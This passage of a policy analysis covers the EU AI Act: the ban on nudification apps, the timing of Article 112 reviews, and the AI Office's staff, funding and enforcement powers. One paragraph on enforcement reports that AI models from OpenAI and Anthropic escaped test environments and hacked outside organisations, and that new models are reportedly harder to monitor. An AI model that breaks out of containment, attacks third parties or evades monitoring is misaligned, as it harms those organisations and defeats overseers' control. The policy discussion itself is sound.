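National authorities and the AI Office enforce the bans. Fines can reach €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's press release of 2 December, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. People can complain to the authorities or go to court. Also on 2 December, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, under the Digital Services Act, what they were doing to stop the spread of nudification apps. It also published draft guidelines on the two bans, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

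Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, who had earlier pointed to existing laws, has changed position. In the European Commission's press release, she argued that removing content after the harm is done is "not nearly enough".

Politicians and civil society reacted publicly much more to the ban than to the report. In Parliament, the Greens/EFA group immediately focused on enforcement, with a campaign page, *Protect women from AI nudifier apps*, that cites research finding sexualised deepfakes of 147 European politicians, 138 of them women.

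Shultz and colleagues want the ban to go further. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 MEPs and found 50 of them, including about one in six of the women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. "Associated" is a broad category here, because the search found manipulated images still online for only eight of the 50, all women. Twenty-two MEPs appeared on "gateway" pages, which show a politician's biography or portrait next to links to nudification apps.

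These pages are a weakness in the ban because a web page with a link is not an AI system, so Article 5 does not apply to it unless its operator also offers the app. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The new paragraph only partly protects against misuse of open models. Someone who removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result as a nudification tool breaks the law, but the original developer is probably not responsible if removing them took significant technical work. Shultz and colleagues also call for checks by app stores, payment providers and web hosts, and criticise the EU for setting no fixed deadline for removing such images, while the United States and the United Kingdom now require removal within 48 hours.

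## The second annual review and the evaluations due from 2028 to 2031

In its first annual report, the European Commission wrote that the next assessment was due in 2026 and that it would publish the findings "once finalised". It set no publication date, so it could publish them in 2027 without breaking that promise.

By early December 2026 there was little public sign of work on the second review. Two European Commission news items from November, *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* and *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, do not mention a second report or consultation. Neither does the summary of that month's AI Board meeting in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). This is only weak evidence that the Commission has not started, because the minutes of the Board's March 2025 meeting did not list the first review either, and the AI Office put its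 questions to the governments seven weeks later.

The Commission promised to collect evidence more systematically for the second review. The AI Office is to work with the AI Board, national authorities and existing networks of national contact points, and to focus on the subjects the first report marked for monitoring. Once it has some experience of enforcement, the Commission also wants to examine how the AI Act works alongside other EU laws, such as the Digital Services Act and consumer law. The first review did little of this, even though the second condition for a new ban depends on it.

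Among other sources, the Commission hoped to use the experience of national market surveillance authorities and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under an authority's supervision. Neither can supply much evidence in 2026, because the authorities could enforce the bans only from 2 August and the Digital Omnibus gives member states until 2 August 2027 to have a sandbox running. An assessment completed by the end of 2026 would rest on five months of enforcement of the original bans, less than one month of the new bans on sexual deepfake systems, and no experience with the high-risk rules.

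The Commission now has advisers it lacked for the first review. The Advisory Forum, which brings together companies, civil society and researchers, first met on 19 June 2026, a month after the first report. In Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, civil society groups had complained about the delay in setting it up. In November the AI Office asked the Forum's members to discuss AI companions or AI agents as possible subjects for advice. Companions have been on the monitoring list since May, but agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, are not. The Office also presented a survey of recent AI capabilities and incidents, which fits the Commission's promise to follow technological developments, though the Commission did not connect it to Article 112.

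### Fixed review dates and postponed rules

The European Union used the Digital Omnibus to postpone the rules for high-risk AI because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for Annex III uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products (Annex I) from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The review dates did not change. The table shows how many months each set of rules will have applied when the evaluations are due. Figures in brackets are for the original timetable.

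| Evaluations due | Enforcement of the original bans and GPAI rules | Annex III rules | Annex I rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2028 | 24 | 8 (24) | 0 (12) |
| 2 August 2029 | 36 | 20 (36) | 12 (24) |
| 2 August 2031 | 60 | 44 (60) | 36 (48) |

Even eight months is optimistic, because the Commission needs time to gather evidence and write the report. The newest incidents in the first annual report were almost a year old when the Commission adopted it. The same delay in 2028 would mean that the evidence stops in the summer of 2027, before the Annex III rules apply.

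At first, the rules will also apply to only some of the systems in use. If a type of high-risk system is lawfully on the market before the rules apply, its provider can keep selling it without meeting them as long as the design does not change significantly. Many recruitment and credit-scoring tools in use in mid-2028 may therefore still be exempt.

The mismatch most weakens the report on Annex III's area headings, because the Commission will have to consider whether the list needs new areas before it knows how well the rules work in the existing eight. The evaluation of voluntary codes of conduct has a similar problem. Under these codes, companies choose to apply the high-risk requirements to other systems, and few are likely to do so while the requirements do not yet bind anyone. The review of the transparency list is less affected, because Article 50 has applied since August 2026.

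The Commission could sensibly treat its 2028 findings on the headings as provisional and return to them in the general evaluation a year later. That evaluation will also be the first scheduled occasion to ask whether the high-risk requirements are right. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that they are excessive and that the Omnibus only gave Brussels more time, delaying the burden on companies without reducing it much.

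### Does the AI Office have enough staff and money?

The AI Office, which the Commission must evaluate by 2 August 2028, has grown considerably from a small base. Half a year before the rules on general-purpose AI took effect in August 2025, the German MEP Axel Voss counted around 85 staff, about 30 of them working on implementing the Act. In 2026 Commissioner Virkkunen told Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

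The published staffing figures are easy to confuse because they count different groups. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted only the unit in charge of the most advanced models. Three days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Office would get 38 more people to monitor AI companies. In late September, the New York Times still put the safety unit at about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The new recruits had presumably not arrived by then, or had joined other units.

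Critics want far more staff. Voss called for over 200 people to implement the rules, and eight think tanks asked the Commission to expand the enforcement team to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short report on a Czech website.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compared the Office's €46.5 million in funding with the £100 million the United Kingdom used to launch its AI safety institute. The comparison is rough, but it understates the difference in one respect, because the Office also has to enforce a law and promote innovation.

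More money alone would not have solved the Office's problems. The post of head of AI safety was vacant from the Office's creation in June 2024 until December 2025 (Bertuzzi, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, 2025). The Office still had no lead scientific adviser then, but it has since appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

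The Digital Omnibus added a legal duty, in the new Article 64(3), to give the AI Office "adequate resources". According to recital 29, the Office should have enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Neither provision sets a figure or changes the EU's budget procedure, so a breach would be hard to prove. The EU's next long-term budget begins in January 2028, seven months before the Commission must report on whether the Office needs more money. If the Commission wants the evaluation to influence that budget, it will have to finish early.

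### Does it have enough power?

The Office has separate powers over GPAI models and over AI systems. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from model providers, obtain access to their models for evaluation and require them to reduce risks. It can fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)).

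For the AI systems under its sole charge, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model, the Digital Omnibus revised Article 75 and added Articles 75a to 75d. These give the Office the powers of a national market surveillance authority. It can:

- open an investigation on its own initiative or after a complaint
- enter a company's premises in the EU and examine its records and data
- recover the cost of its supervision from a company that broke the rules
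- accept binding commitments and impose fines and periodic penalties

The same law gave the Office more work. Providers of the high-risk systems it supervises must report serious incidents to it. The Office is also responsible for any outside assessment those systems need before they go on sale, though certification bodies will do the testing and the providers will pay. When a national authority reports a suspected infringement, the Office has four months to say whether it will act. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports that the Office estimates it needs 53 more staff for centralised enforcement and an EU-level sandbox.

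Before August 2026 the AI Office worked with providers mostly through what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, meaning the most advanced ones (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, had found the earlier supervision very cooperative.

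The Office also had to deal with a serious incident that happened before its powers took effect. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. The Office has asked both companies about every case in which a model escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they have changed since. According to Uuk, the Commission also wants to know more about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

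These incidents may reveal a gap in the Act itself, which generally exempts testing before a model's release. According to Uuk's summary, the New York Times described the Hugging Face breach as a murky area for enforcement for this reason. More inspectors would not help if the Act does not cover the stage at which the danger arises. The Commission should examine this in its evaluation, but it need not wait until 2028, because Article 112(10) lets it propose amendments at any time.

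Voss, who belongs to the same German party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, returned to the subject after the incidents. He said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology. In the remarks that Uuk reports, Virkkunen did not answer this directly but promised that the EU would keep enforcing its rules. Her earlier reply to Parliament is closer to a defence. Its figures on technical staff show that the Office has some expertise, but not that it has enough.

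Four months is too short a time to judge the Office by its results. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations working on AI policy, have asked EU leaders to make sure the requests for information lead to further steps where necessary, from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. What happens after the companies reply will be better evidence for the 2028 evaluation than the number of requests.

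### How the GPAI rules come under review

Article 112 does not single out the GPAI chapter, so the duties of model providers first come up for review in the general evaluation of 2029, four years after they began to apply. That is a long interval for the part of the Act that covers the fastest-changing technology. The 2028 reports will deal only with the authority that enforces these duties and with energy standards. Enforcement of the duties comes up again in the 2031 assessment.

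Article 56(6) partly fills the gap by requiring the Commission to assess whether codes of practice cover the Act's obligations and to publish that assessment. The Commission must also regularly evaluate whether the codes achieve their objectives, but the Article does not expressly require it to publish those evaluations. Most providers of the most advanced models have signed one such code, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out how to meet the Act's requirements.

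The Commission and the AI Board found the GPAI code adequate in August 2025, shortly after its publication. They judged only the text, since nobody could yet know how companies would apply it. The Digital Omnibus has since removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect.

Evaluating the code in practice will be harder. The three organisations behind the open letter point out that the most demanding obligations rely on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify these, for example on computing power and test results. Without that ability, the Commission could check whether companies have filed the right documents, but not whether the documents are accurate.

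### What the 2028 indicators will show

Paragraph 4 requires the 2028 report to cover four indicators. Two of them, the resources of national authorities and the available standards, are directly relevant to the postponement, because it was made when authorities and standards were missing.

The data will have gaps, however. Member states report on their authorities' money and staff every two years, starting in August 2025 (Technology's Legal Edge, *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect*, 2025). The last regular figures before the 2028 report will therefore date from August 2027, four months before the Annex III rules apply. The Commission can and should ask for newer figures.

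The indicator on fines covers only those imposed by member states, not those imposed by the AI Office, which matter more now that the Office supervises GPAI models and many of the most widely used AI systems. A low national total could mean that companies comply, that national authorities are too weak to act, or that the AI Office is handling the important cases.

The indicator on companies entering the market is even harder to interpret, because investment and demand for AI affect it at least as much as regulation does. None of the four indicators measures harm to people. To measure that, the Commission will need incident reports and complaints, which paragraph 4 does not prevent it from using.

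### A separate EU agency?

In 2029 the European Commission must assess whether the EU needs an agency to fix any shortcomings in enforcement, and in 2031 it must consider the question again and may make a proposal. An agency would require new legislation. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, so even a proposal in 2029 might not produce a working agency before the early 2030s.

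Parliament has been the main supporter of a more independent body, and proposed one in 2023. The best argument for it is that the Commission enforces the AI Act while also conducting trade policy and promoting European industry. According to the New York Times article that Uuk summarises, von der Leyen and her commissioners are still weighing stricter regulation against its economic and geopolitical drawbacks. McNeil notes that large EU fines on American technology companies have irritated President Trump. An agency less exposed to these pressures might find it easier to open a case against a powerful company.

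The main argument against an agency is coherence. Parliament and the Council relied on it in recital 32 of the Omnibus when they put AI systems in the largest platforms and search engines under the Commission, which already supervises those services under the Digital Services Act. In an analysis of ChatGPT, which now falls under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface recommends that the two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments. She does not argue against an agency, but such cooperation is probably easier within one institution. EU case law also limits how much discretion the institutions can delegate to an agency, so the Commission might have to keep some of the most important decisions.

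Whether an agency would help depends on what the Commission finds in 2028. If the AI Office lacks people and money, a new agency would compete for the same budget and lose time being set up. If the Office has the means but political considerations hold it back, the case for a separate agency is much stronger. In the statements that Uuk reports, Voss and the signatories of the open letter have so far concentrated on staff and enforcement.

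### Who checks the Commission?

The Commission has mixed incentives when it evaluates the AI Office, which is one of its own departments. It may be reluctant to admit that enforcement has failed, and it would give up power if it recommended an independent agency. But describing the Office as short of staff would support a request for more money. The evaluation is therefore likely to be biased towards a larger AI Office inside the Commission, which may be the right answer but needs to be tested independently.

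Several bodies could assess the AI Office's work. The scientific panel of 60 independent experts knows that work first-hand and contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Advisory Forum has elected one co-chair from civil society and one from business. The European Court of Auditors can examine the Commission's performance on its own initiative.

The panel and the Forum are less independent when they judge the Office than when they advise it. The panel works closely with the Office, and the Office proposed the topics for the Forum's discussion in November. Parliament is better placed to ask uncomfortable questions. Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models, and Virkkunen gave the staff figures in her answer. Parliament will also receive the 2028 evaluation of the Office, which Article 112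 does not require the Commission to publish.
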